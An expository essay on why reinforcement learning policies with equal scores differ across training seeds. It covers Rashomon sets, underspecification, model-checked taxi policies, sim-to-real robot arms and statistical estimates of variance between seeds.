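# Why equally good trained policies differ: task structure or random seed

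## What it means for equally good policies to differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state, repeating this until the episode ends. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose each action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its units) so the agent collects more reward.

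A policy is usually scored by its return, the total reward in an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. For rewards R₁, R₂, R₃, …, the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Two policies are equally good when the measure in use shows no difference between their scores on the training task.

Because training involves chance, researchers who train the same agent twenty times, changing only the random seed, may get twenty policies with about the same return that still take different routes, rely on different parts of their input, or behave differently in situations that training did not include. The task may have several solutions that different runs found, or the differences may be due to luck and mean nothing. Both explanations can be true of the same set of runs, but to see how, we have to specify exactly what varies and what we are comparing.

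### What the training seed changes

A computer generates random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In reinforcement learning, these numbers determine the network's initial weights, the order of its training data, the environments and chance events the agent encounters, and the random actions it takes to explore their effects.

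In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) measured the effects of individual sources of chance. They trained agents on the Atari game Breakout by deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate the return from each possible action. When they controlled every source of chance, five runs were identical, including their weights. They then let one source at a time vary across five runs of 20 million steps each.

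| What varied between the five runs | Mean final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Choice of stored data for each update | 132.8 | 6.7% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 16.9% |
| Chance events in the environment | 29.0 | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% |

Each row has only five runs, so the ranking of the rows is not very reliable. The environment row also comes from a different version of the game, in which the agent's previous action repeats with probability 0.25. The graphics processor row is more informative. The processor's arithmetic rounds slightly differently from run to run, and that alone spread the final scores by 12%. Such small differences grow because an agent gathers its own training data. A rounding difference eventually changes one action, which leads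 to new states. Those states enter the training data, and the next version of the policy differs a little more. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. Supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, has no such loop, which is one reason findings about seeds may not carry over from one kind of learning to the other.

No seed controls the rounding, so training is somewhat more random than the seed alone accounts for. The Breakout runs show how much chance affects a run, but they ended with different scores, so their policies are not equally good. A comparison of equally good policies has to start by excluding the runs that did worse.

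Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a learning algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and each trained agent to an individual rat. Agents differ in their initial weights (nature) and in the stream of experience they encounter (nurture). Watching one rat run a maze once is not enough to describe the subspecies. Similarly, an algorithm produces a distribution of agents, and a single training run is one draw from it.

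A finished policy can play many different games with the same weights, because it may choose its actions at random and the environment may also respond randomly. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained policies from ten seeds with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then had every finished policy play 100 games. In one case, all ten policies had much the same wide spread of scores, so anyone who watched only a few games of each would have seen differences between seeds that were not there. On Space Invaders, however, the seeds did differ, and the pooled scores of the ten policies fell into two clusters. Similarly, two different answers from one finished language model to the same prompt are no evidence of what a second training run would have produced.

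### Why one task can have many equally good policies

Optimal actions can tie even on a three-by-three board with a wall in the centre square. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, moves one square at a time, and receives a reward of 1 on reaching the top right corner, which ends the episode. It can get there in four moves by going up the left side and along the top, or along the bottom and up the right side. These are the two shortest routes, and with γ = 0.9 each gives a return of 0.9³, or 0.729, so "up" and "right" are tied as optimal actions in the starting corner. The task determines the best achievable return from every square, but not which of the tied actions a policy takes. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability in the starting corner is also optimal.

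This tie comes from a symmetry. Reflecting the board in the diagonal from start to goal, and swapping "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", gives the same task. A task symmetry is any relabelling of states, actions or observations that leaves the task and its rewards unchanged. It turns each optimal policy into an optimal policy, often a different one. In games for two partners, symmetries allow arbitrary conventions, so partners trained separately may follow conflicting ones. Ties can also occur without a symmetry, as when two roads on an irregular map happen to be the same length.

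Equally good policies can also differ in what they would do in states they never reach. A policy that takes the left side never stands in the bottom right corner, so its return is the same whatever it would do there. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) describe this in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* using occupancy, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and action. Occupancy and reward together determine a policy's value, but occupancy does not determine how the policy behaves in states it cannot reach. With only nine squares, exploration during training will usually have covered the far corner anyway, but a large environment has many states that no run ever visits. A network's behaviour in those states results from its initial weights and what it learned elsewhere. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's strong backgammon program, may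 well have played badly in a large share of all possible positions, since games against experts never reached them. If conditions change after training and such states start to matter, the training score does not show which of the equally good policies will cope. Researchers call this problem underspecification.

The remaining source of multiplicity is the network itself. Swapping two hidden units (units between input and output), together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, because the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of M units has M! such orderings, as *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. Even a layer of 64 units has about 10⁸⁹. According to a proposition in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023), if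 the initial weights within each layer are independent draws from one distribution, training is equally likely to arrive at every reordering of a given network. The ordering a run ends with is therefore random, whatever the task.

### The Rashomon effect and the four levels of comparison

Equally good policies that differ are an example of what the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it. Breiman's simplest example was a linear regression that may use only five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and he compared three equations with errors within 1% of each other. Two of them shared one variable but gave it quite different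 weights, and the third had no variable in common with either, so the three equations differ on which variables matter. Breiman had also trained one small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

Later authors defined "about equal" using a tolerance, ε. In *Allocation Multiplicity* by Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), the Rashomon set contains every model in a given class whose loss exceeds that of a baseline model by at most ε. Changing the seed or initial weights can produce different members of the set, but so can changing the data, input features or model class. Shihab and colleagues apply the definition to reinforcement learning, where the set contains every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible value. With a large ε, almost any task appears to have many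 solutions, so a count of "equally good" policies means little unless ε is given.

A tolerance on the score doesn't define what it means for two policies to differ. Researchers compare policies at four levels: weights, internal activity, behaviour in training conditions, and behaviour in new conditions (out-of-distribution behaviour). A solution type is a class of policies that solve the task in the same way at the chosen level. Two policies can share a solution type at one level but not at another.

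Raw weights are the least informative level of comparison, because hidden units can be reordered without changing the function. Comparing internal activity can avoid this problem, but it is still sensitive to other changes that leave the function the same. A common method measures how similar the hidden units' responses are for every pair of inputs, and reordering the units does not affect the result. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proved that other changes to the weights alter these similarities without changing the function. For example, one can add a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are zero. The unit contributes nothing to the output but still counts in the comparison. One can also duplicate a unit and split its outgoing weights between the copies or, for some types of unit, double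 the incoming weights and halve the outgoing ones.

The demonstration used XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Given spare units, networks could have nearly uncorrelated internal activity even when they computed the same function, and highly correlated activity even when they computed different ones. So a difference in activity between two seeds does not by itself show a difference in computation. The proofs, which cover networks with one hidden layer, also provide a partial remedy. Under certain conditions, choosing the version of the network with the smallest weights makes the activity pattern unique, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function.

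The same experiment also separates the two behavioural levels. Training from random initial weights produced six distinct two-unit networks that solve XOR, and they fell into two families. Both families give the correct outputs for the task's four possible inputs, but they compute different functions over the space around those inputs. A behavioural test can therefore distinguish the families only if it includes points from that space.

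Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for different models with equal error. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) reserve it for policies that visit the same states, take the same actions and differ only internally. They treat optimal policies that follow different strategies as a separate, already familiar matter.

Variation at one level is also a poor guide to variation at the next. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five supervised classification datasets, varying only the initial weights, the data order or the dropout pattern (which units training switches off at random). On the three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally left fewer networks within a given distance of the best one, but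 these networks tended to disagree on more inputs than the larger groups produced by reshuffled data or dropout. When they agreed, they also tended to rely on more varied features. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was half a percentage point or less, but at least two of the near-best networks gave different labels for up to about half of the test images. This measure is strict, because one differing network in a large pool is enough to count an image as disputed.

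### Two readings of the same variation

Suppose half of the runs on a task settle on one type of solution and half on another. On a structural reading, this split is a stable property of the task and the training method together, even though the result of any single run looks like noise. Runs can divide this way only if both types of solution exist and training can find both. Another laboratory that ran the same code enough times with its own seeds would also get nearly the same proportions.

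On the sceptical reading, only the random draws can explain why run 7 differs from run 8. The task was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the difference, and neither can quality, since the returns are equal. The Rashomon effect, in which many different models are equally good, also supports this reading. Breiman used it against statisticians who fit a model and then read nature's mechanism off it. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, infers that one could not determine which of these models generated the data. Someone who analyses a single trained policy and announces how the task "is solved" risks the same mistake.

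A little information theory shows that the two readings answer different questions. Let T be the task, S all the randomness of training, and Z the solution type at which a run arrives, with the learning procedure held fixed for now. T and S together determine Z: repeat the training with the same draws and the same policy comes out, as it did in the controlled Breakout runs. Write H(Z|T) for the uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains for someone who knows the task, and I(Z;S|T) for the part of that uncertainty which knowledge of S would remove. By definition

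I(Z;S|T) = H(Z|T) − H(Z|T,S).

The last term is zero, because nothing about Z is uncertain once T and S are both known. Hence

H(Z|T) = I(Z;S|T).

On a fixed task, all the variation between runs comes from the randomness of training, as the sceptic claims, and no experiment could show otherwise. (If a researcher sorts policies into types after watching only a few games of each, H(Z|T,S) is no longer zero, and some of the apparent variation is measurement error.) But the identity applies to one task at a time. It does not limit how P(Z|T), the probability of each solution type given the task, changes from one task to another, and those changes can carry information about the task.

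Suppose task A is the nine-square board, and half of the seeds lead to the left-hand route and half to the right-hand one. The variation in route is then H(Z|T=A) = 1 bit, all of it due to the seed. In task B, a second wall blocks the right-hand route, so every successful run goes left and the variation is 0 bits.

Suppose someone picks task A or B by tossing a coin, trains one policy on it, and shows a colleague only the route, which reflects both the task and the luck of the run. Over both tasks, the left-hand route has probability 3/4 and the right-hand route 1/4, so the uncertainty about the route is about 0.81 bits. Once the task is known, the uncertainty is 1 bit for A and 0 bits for B, or 0.5 bits on average. The difference, I(Z;T) ≈ 0.31 bits, is how much the colleague learns about the task, on average, from one route. A right-hand route means the task was A, while a left-hand route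 only lowers the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/3. From ten runs on the same task, the colleague would learn about 0.99 of the 1 bit needed to identify it, because ten runs on A would all go left only once in 1,024 times.

How much successful runs vary depends on the level at which they are compared. On task A, they vary by 0 bits in their returns and 1 bit in their routes. If the policy has one hidden layer of 64 distinct units, the order of those units varies by log₂(64!), or about 296 bits. The order varies in the same way on task B, so this variation carries no information about the task. A large spread between runs is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a task has a rich structure.

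The even split on task A was an assumption, and the task does not guarantee it. Bias in the learning program can change the split even when the board stays the same. Suppose the program breaks ties in favour of the first action in its list, "up", and this sends every run left. The variation on A then drops to zero, although the board still has two equally short routes, and the route no longer distinguishes A from B. If 90% of runs on A went left instead, a run's route would provide about 0.05 bits of information about the task. If 90% went right, it would provide about 0.76 bits.

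An experimenter who trains with many seeds therefore estimates the distribution of solutions given the task, the architecture and the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), not the task's contribution alone. For example, Clary and colleagues found that policies trained on the Atari game Q*bert with one algorithm, A2C, had scores in two separate clusters, with few near the average. The clusters did not appear with either of the other two algorithms, so the researchers concluded that the game was probably not the cause. They could conclude this because they had tested different algorithms on the same game, whereas more seeds of A2C would only have confirmed the clusters.

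## Taxi policies that behave identically but work differently inside

To compare only the inner workings of policies, a researcher first has to find policies that behave alike. Gross and colleagues trained 100 networks, each from a different seed, to drive a simulated taxi. They proved that 82 of them drove identically, then looked for differences inside those 82. Each network learned to copy one expert's choices through supervised learning, without rewards.

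### The taxi and its expert

The taxi has to collect passengers and take them to their destinations without running out of fuel. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes the same environment in more detail. The grid is five by five, and the tank holds 10 units of fuel. Every action away from the petrol station uses one unit, and the tank refills when the taxi leaves the station. The first job alone takes a full tank, so the taxi has to stop for fuel. The first passenger always has the same location and destination, while later passengers have random ones.

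A network receives ten numbers as input: the coordinates of the taxi, the passenger and the destination (two each), the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, how many jobs the taxi has completed, and a flag called "done". Its six possible actions are moving in each of the four directions, picking up and dropping off.

Gross and colleagues produced an expert policy for completing five jobs using Storm, a program that can compute an optimal policy from a complete mathematical model of an environment. They recorded the expert's action in every state of the model and trained the networks on these pairs of states and actions, a method called behavioural cloning. Every network had the same training data, and only the seed differed.

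### How to prove that two policies behave the same

Once the policy is fixed, each state leads to one action, which leads to one or more next states with known probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. It is called the induced Markov chain because the policy and the environment together determine it.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presented the tool that builds this chain. The tool starts in the initial state, feeds that state to the network, reads off the action, and adds every state that action could lead to. It then does the same for each new state until no more appear. The chain is usually much smaller than the full model. In one example from the paper, the model of a two-job taxi had 8,576 states, and a trained policy could reach only 252 of them.

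Storm then calculates the probability of success. Let p(s) be the probability of completing all the jobs from state s. It is 1 once the jobs are complete and 0 once the tank is empty. For every other state,

p(s) = Σ P(s, s′) p(s′),

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all possible next states. Solving these equations gives the probability from the start, up to a small numerical error. This kind of calculation is known as probabilistic model checking.

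Test drives would give only an estimate. A policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a failure. Two policies that never fail may also take different routes, which a success rate cannot reveal. If their chains are identical, however, they visit the same states with the same probabilities. (The chain does not record the names of actions, so swapping two actions with exactly the same effect would make no difference to it.)

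The 100 networks produced 10 different chains. The 82 networks in the largest class completed five jobs with probability 1. The other 18 did so with lower probability, and some never did. So every network that fully succeeded behaved the same way, but this probably has more to do with the expert they copied than with the task. If networks learned to cross the nine-square board by copying an expert that always went left, every good copy would go left too, even though the route on the right is just as short.

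### Different rankings of the same inputs

Gross and colleagues examined the 82 networks using saliency, which measures how strongly each input affects the output. Saliency is based on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. They combined these gradients over all the states in the training data and ranked each network's ten inputs by saliency.

The rankings differed across networks. The paper lists 21 networks that share their ranking with at least one other, and these have nine different rankings between them. If the list is complete, each of the other 61 networks has its own ranking, so the 82 networks have 70 different rankings even though they behave identically.

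The nine published rankings are very similar, though. All of them put "done" first, then fuel and the taxi's two coordinates in some order, then the passenger flag. The job counter and the coordinates of the passenger and destination fill the last five places, in varying order. A ranking does not show how far apart the scores are, so two networks' rankings may differ because of a tiny difference in score.

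The policies in Gross and colleagues' Rashomon set must have the same training data and the same induced chain, but every two must differ on a chosen internal measure, so two networks with the same ranking cannot both be members. The definition does not use a tolerance on the score. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) note in *Rashomon in the Streets* that definitions vary with the purpose of the study, but this one makes the set depend heavily on the measure. If the measure were only which inputs are in the top five, all 21 listed networks would count as identical.

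### What happened after the fifth job

Gross and colleagues then took a Rashomon set of five policies and raised the number of jobs, without any further training. Model checking gave these probabilities of completing all of them:

| | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs | 10 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
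| Policy 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 4 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Policy 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average of the five | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.423 | 0.046 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority vote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Permissive policy, best case | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With seven jobs, policy 2 always succeeds and policies 1 and 3 never do. This is a small, exact example of underspecification, because no test in the five-job world could have distinguished them.

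The number of jobs only determines when an episode ends, so all five policies drive identically until they have delivered the fifth passenger. They start the sixth job from the same states with the same fuel, so any difference in their results comes from what they do after that point. In training, the episode ended when the counter reached 5, so no network had encountered a taxi with five jobs done and another passenger waiting.

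Gross found the same pattern in untrained networks. Two language models directly wrote the weights of six small networks for a taxi with two jobs. All six completed two jobs with probability 1. Four of them also completed three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. A rule such as "refuel when necessary, pick up, drop off" works for any number of jobs, but a network can also complete two jobs perfectly with a rule that depends on the counter.

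### Combining the five policies

The five policies are indistinguishable in the original world, so someone choosing one in advance could only pick at random. Gross and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. The first was a majority vote, which takes the action that most of the networks choose in the current state. At seven jobs the vote always succeeds, even though three of the five networks usually or always fail, because they make their mistakes in different states, where the others can outvote them. At eight jobs the vote never succeeds, while a random pick would succeed 4.6% of the time and policy 2 alone 23%. The vote helps at six and seven jobs, but the majority can also outvote a network that is right.

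The second combination was a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state. It allowed every action that at least one of the five networks would choose. The result is no longer a Markov chain, because the choice among the allowed actions is still open. Storm can calculate the success probability for the best and worst possible choices, and the 100% in the table is the best case. It shows that a policy that always completes ten jobs exists among the allowed actions. Each of the other rows gives the success rate of a policy that already specifies which actions to take.

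The same table shows that the permissive policy's worst case is 0 from seven jobs onwards, because always doing what policy 1 would do is permitted, and policy 1 never completes seven jobs. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) accept a permissive policy only if the goal holds whichever allowed actions the controller takes. The taxi's permissive policy would fail this test. In the paper's example, a robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average. It may set off south or east because one route takes 3.5 moves on average and the other takes 5.

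Keeping only the allowed actions shrinks the model from 72,064 states to 6,209, which makes it easier to search for a good policy, and Storm can extract the best one from the smaller model. But this requires an accurate model of the new conditions, and anyone who has one could also compute the best policy from the full model, if it fits in memory. It is also unclear how much the trained networks contributed. The best case would be at least as good if all six actions were allowed everywhere, so a useful comparison would be a permissive policy that allows the same number of actions in each state but chooses them at random.

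### Do the rankings explain the failures?

Gross and colleagues conclude that internal differences show up when conditions change. Their experiment shows that policies with the same behaviour can have different rankings and can later fail at different points, but not that the difference in rankings causes or predicts the difference in failures. To show that, they would also need to test whether networks with identical rankings fail at the same points. The 82 networks include at least three trios and six pairs with identical rankings that they could use.

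The published numbers give some reason for doubt. If the policy labels match across the paper's two tables, policies 4 and 5 have the same input ranking except that the taxi's two coordinates swap places. The counter, which takes on new values after the fifth job, ranks seventh for both. Yet at seven jobs, one policy succeeds 17.6% of the time and the other 94%.

Some of the differences in ranking may also reflect different behaviour in states the policies never visit, rather than different ways of producing the same behaviour. The proof of identical behaviour covers only the states that the policies reach, while the saliency scores cover all the states in the training data. If the proportions are similar to those of the two-job taxi, the policies never visit most of these states, and the 82 networks may well choose different actions there. Gross gives an idea of how large such disagreements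 can be, since two of the networks that language models wrote chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs every time.

Even two networks that agree everywhere can have different input rankings. A network typically computes a score for each action, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, a function that depends only on the differences between scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) of the input x to all the scores therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, but changes the gradient of each score by the gradient of g. If g is a large multiple of the fuel level, fuel moves to the top of the ranking and the taxi drives exactly as before. This applies to gradients of the raw scores but not to gradients of the probabilities.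 Gross and colleagues say only that their method is gradient-based, so it is unclear whether their rankings could change in this way.

It is also odd that "done" ranks first. Judging by its name, the flag marks the end of an episode. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, and no network can be using it to decide where to drive. A gradient measures how the output would change if the flag changed, even if the flag never does. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, criticise explanations of this kind for depending on how a model responds to inputs unlike the real data. They also show that different methods can disagree about the same prediction. When a network predicted that a patient had diabetes, a gradient method ranked a family-history score first, while SHAP, another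 common method, ranked glucose first.

A better test of what a policy relies on is to change an input and watch what the policy does. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, did this with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the Atari game Amidar. Saliency maps suggested that the displayed score was important to the agent, so the researchers altered the display in four ways. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed, and the changes in reward and saliency were only weakly correlated (0.041 to 0.274). The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them with experiments. For the taxi, one could change only the job counter and see which networks choose a different action.

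### What imitation leaves out

Behavioural cloning gave all 100 networks the same data, which makes it easier to trace their differences to the seed. But it also removes much of the effect a seed has in reinforcement learning. The networks did not explore, so there was no cascading effect as in the Breakout runs. Where several actions were equally good, the expert had already chosen one. The data also included the right action for states that a competent taxi never enters, while a reinforcement learning agent learns mostly from the states it visits.

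Taxis trained by reinforcement learning from different seeds might therefore fall into several successful classes with different routes, and might differ even more in unfamiliar states. Gross, Jansen and colleagues trained two taxi policies by deep Q-learning but used the same seed for both, so the comparison across seeds remains to be made. For agents that gather their own experience, they suggest pruning one trained network, which means removing some of its connections, in ways that preserve its behaviour. The resulting policies would behave alike and differ inside, but because they would all come from one training run, comparing them would not reveal how much separate runs differ.

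## Robot policies that differ by seed when conditions change

The five taxi policies behaved differently only after the fifth job, in situations their training had not covered. This problem is larger for robots trained in simulation, because the real world always differs somewhat from the simulator.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. The paper studies supervised learning, where researchers often blamed failures in new conditions on the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink did help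 to predict the labels, so retraining with another seed would probably produce the same defect. In an underspecified problem, however, a sound model can score as well as a defective one, and chance determines which of them a run returns, so the defects should vary from seed to seed.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and about 4.5% in the second. A program that fits the early counts could return either pair, depending on where its search starts.

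The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. On held-out photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the standard test does not cover. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

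D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether the networks differed by more than chance would produce. They did on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings (p = 0.002), so some of the 50 networks really were better than others at this test. The differences on ImageNet were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.203). *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports the ImageNet result. In standard image classification, seeds that were "lucky" on one set of test data did no better than average on a second set, although the paper also describes two cases with large real differences between runs.

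### Policies that drop the peg

For a robot trained in simulation, the standard test takes place in the simulator and the stress test in the real world. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning without human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a peg and insert it in a hole. Episodes began in many different states, with the peg on the table, held in the air or already partly in the hole. The reward was mainly for success, with small bonuses for getting the gripper near the peg and the peg near its goal, and penalties for large or jerky movements. It did not specify how to turn the peg the right way round.

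Different seeds produced quite different behaviour. Some policies learned to reorient the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This works in the simulator, but it often fails on the real arm because it needs precise timing and a gripper that behaves as expected. The simulated gripper only approximates the real one because the physics engine cannot represent its closed linkage. Another strategy, turning the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, also often fails there because the simulated contact forces are slightly wrong.

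Yin and colleagues chose a policy for the real arm by training policies with several seeds, adding random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator, and keeping the one that succeeded most often. Noise does more damage to the drop strategy, probably because a policy that has let go of the peg can do nothing about it until it lands. A policy that keeps hold of the peg can correct a small error at its next action, a tenth of a second later.

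The researchers write that success under noise "correlates well with real-world performance". They give no correlation coefficient, number of seeds or real-world results for the policies they rejected, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. Their final system inserted the real peg in 35 of 41 attempts, but only 9 of those succeeded without a second grasp or insertion. The real arm was also controlled by a second network rather than the selected policy itself. This network was trained with supervised learning to reproduce the behaviour of a simulation-trained policy from camera images. A direct test would put several seeds, including those that did badly under noise, through the whole process and compare their success on the real arm.

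Selection can also only choose among the strategies that training has produced. The alternative is to change the training so that fragile strategies earn less reward. Yin and colleagues did some of this by hand. For example, they halved the range of the simulated wrist joints so that policies could not learn to depend on extreme rotations. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk while a small neural network disturbed the forces at its joints. The network had new random weights in each episode, so a gait that worked under only one exact version of the physics would score badly. Both methods change the task, which changes how likely training is to produce each type of solution.

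### Separating seed differences from luck in testing

A simulator can test a policy thousands of times, but each test on a real robot takes a person's time. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) reports 1,340 tests on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones and drop the green one in a basket within 30 seconds. The four types of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5) all learned by imitating human demonstrations, which is supervised learning. Training runs with the same policy type and number of demonstrations used the same demonstrations and differed mainly in the seed. Most policies had one test at each of ten fixed arrangements of the balls.

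Ten tests do not measure a policy very precisely. Cowling compared 12 pairs of repeat tests, each pair on the same trained policy, and the two scores in a pair differed by an average of 2 out of 10. Policies from two seeds that score 4 and 6 may therefore be equally good.

Repeated scores make it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from the seeds. Suppose each seed's policy has its own true success rate, and these rates have mean p and variance σ² across seeds. If each policy has n independent tests, the variance of the number of successes is

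np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)σ².

The first term is the evaluation variance, which would exist even if every seed were equally good. The second term comes from real differences between seeds.

With 50 demonstrations, the four ACT seeds succeeded 2, 6, 6 and 4 times out of 10. They succeeded in 18 of 40 tests overall, so p is about 0.45 and the evaluation variance is 10 × 0.45 × 0.55 ≈ 2.48. The squared distances from the mean score of 4.5 are 6.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 11. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of seeds, gives an observed variance of 3.67. This is about 1.5 times the evaluation variance, a difference that happens easily by chance with four seeds.

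The table shows the same calculation for SmolVLA. The last row shows how often the arm started moving at all. The p-values are from Cowling's exact tests of whether all the seeds have the same rate.

| | Four seeds, out of 10 | Observed variance | Evaluation variance | Estimated σ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, successes, 50 demonstrations | 2, 6, 6, 4 | 3.67 | 2.48 | 12 points | 0.27 |
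| SmolVLA, successes, 50 demonstrations | 3, 9, 3, 6 | 8.25 | 2.49 | 25 points | 0.022 |
| SmolVLA, starts, 200 demonstrations | 2, 3, 6, 10 | 12.92 | 2.49 | 34 points | 0.001 |

ACT's 12 points could have arisen without any difference between seeds, but a moderate difference is also possible because, as Cowling notes, four seeds with ten tests each can reveal only large effects. The second row is less convincing than it looks, because 50 demonstrations is one of five amounts Cowling tried. Across all five, the variance in SmolVLA's successes was 1.6 times what chance would produce (p = 0.06), compared with 1.4 times for ACT (p = 0.16). The evidence that SmolVLA's seeds differ is strongest for starting.

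The calculation assumes that a policy's success rate stays the same from one session to the next, which can be checked by testing the same policy again. In Cowling's 12 pairs of repeat tests, 40 of the 120 results changed, close to the 44 expected from independent tests at a constant rate. However, none of the repeats in the main comparison involved ACT or SmolVLA, and for Diffusion Policy the assumption looks doubtful. One Diffusion Policy model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, but in only 2 of 10 six days later. When the idle opening was cut from the demonstrations, the variance between different Diffusion Policy models was 3.0 times what chance would produce, and the variance between repeats of the same model was 2.2 times. Some of the apparent difference between seeds may therefore be a difference between test sessions.

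### Arms that never start

With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA's four seeds differed mainly in how often the arm moved at all. When it moved, they succeeded in 1 of 2, 3 of 3, 4 of 6 and 7 of 10 tests, with no detectable difference between seeds (p = 0.75). The pattern was less clear with 50 demonstrations, where one seed moved the arm in nine tests but succeeded in only three.

An arm may stay still because the demonstrations typically begin with 2.8 seconds in which the operator does not move. SmolVLA predicts only about 1.7 seconds of movement at a time, so in many opening frames the correct prediction is to do nothing. Diffusion Policy predicts about as far ahead, and when Cowling retrained it without the idle opening, its failures to start fell from 106 of 110 tests to 15 of 150. SmolVLA's failures probably have the same cause, but this is untested because SmolVLA was not retrained this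 way. The explanation is incomplete, because π0.5 learned from the same uncut demonstrations, predicts as far ahead as SmolVLA, and always started.

Most tests also had about half the light of the demonstrations, but this does not seem to explain SmolVLA's failures. In a separate comparison of five SmolVLA policies, the arm started in 36 of 50 tests in bright light and 32 of 50 in dim light.

A standard test would not have found the problem. In a follow-up, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) measured how far each policy's predicted actions were from the operator's in 25 held-out demonstrations. SmolVLA policies trained on the same data with different seeds differed by only about 1% on this measure. The operator always moved eventually, so the held-out demonstrations contain no example of an arm that fails to start. The most similar frames are the idle ones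 at the beginning, where staying still is correct. Cowling proposes testing for this failure by showing each policy the opening frames and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second.

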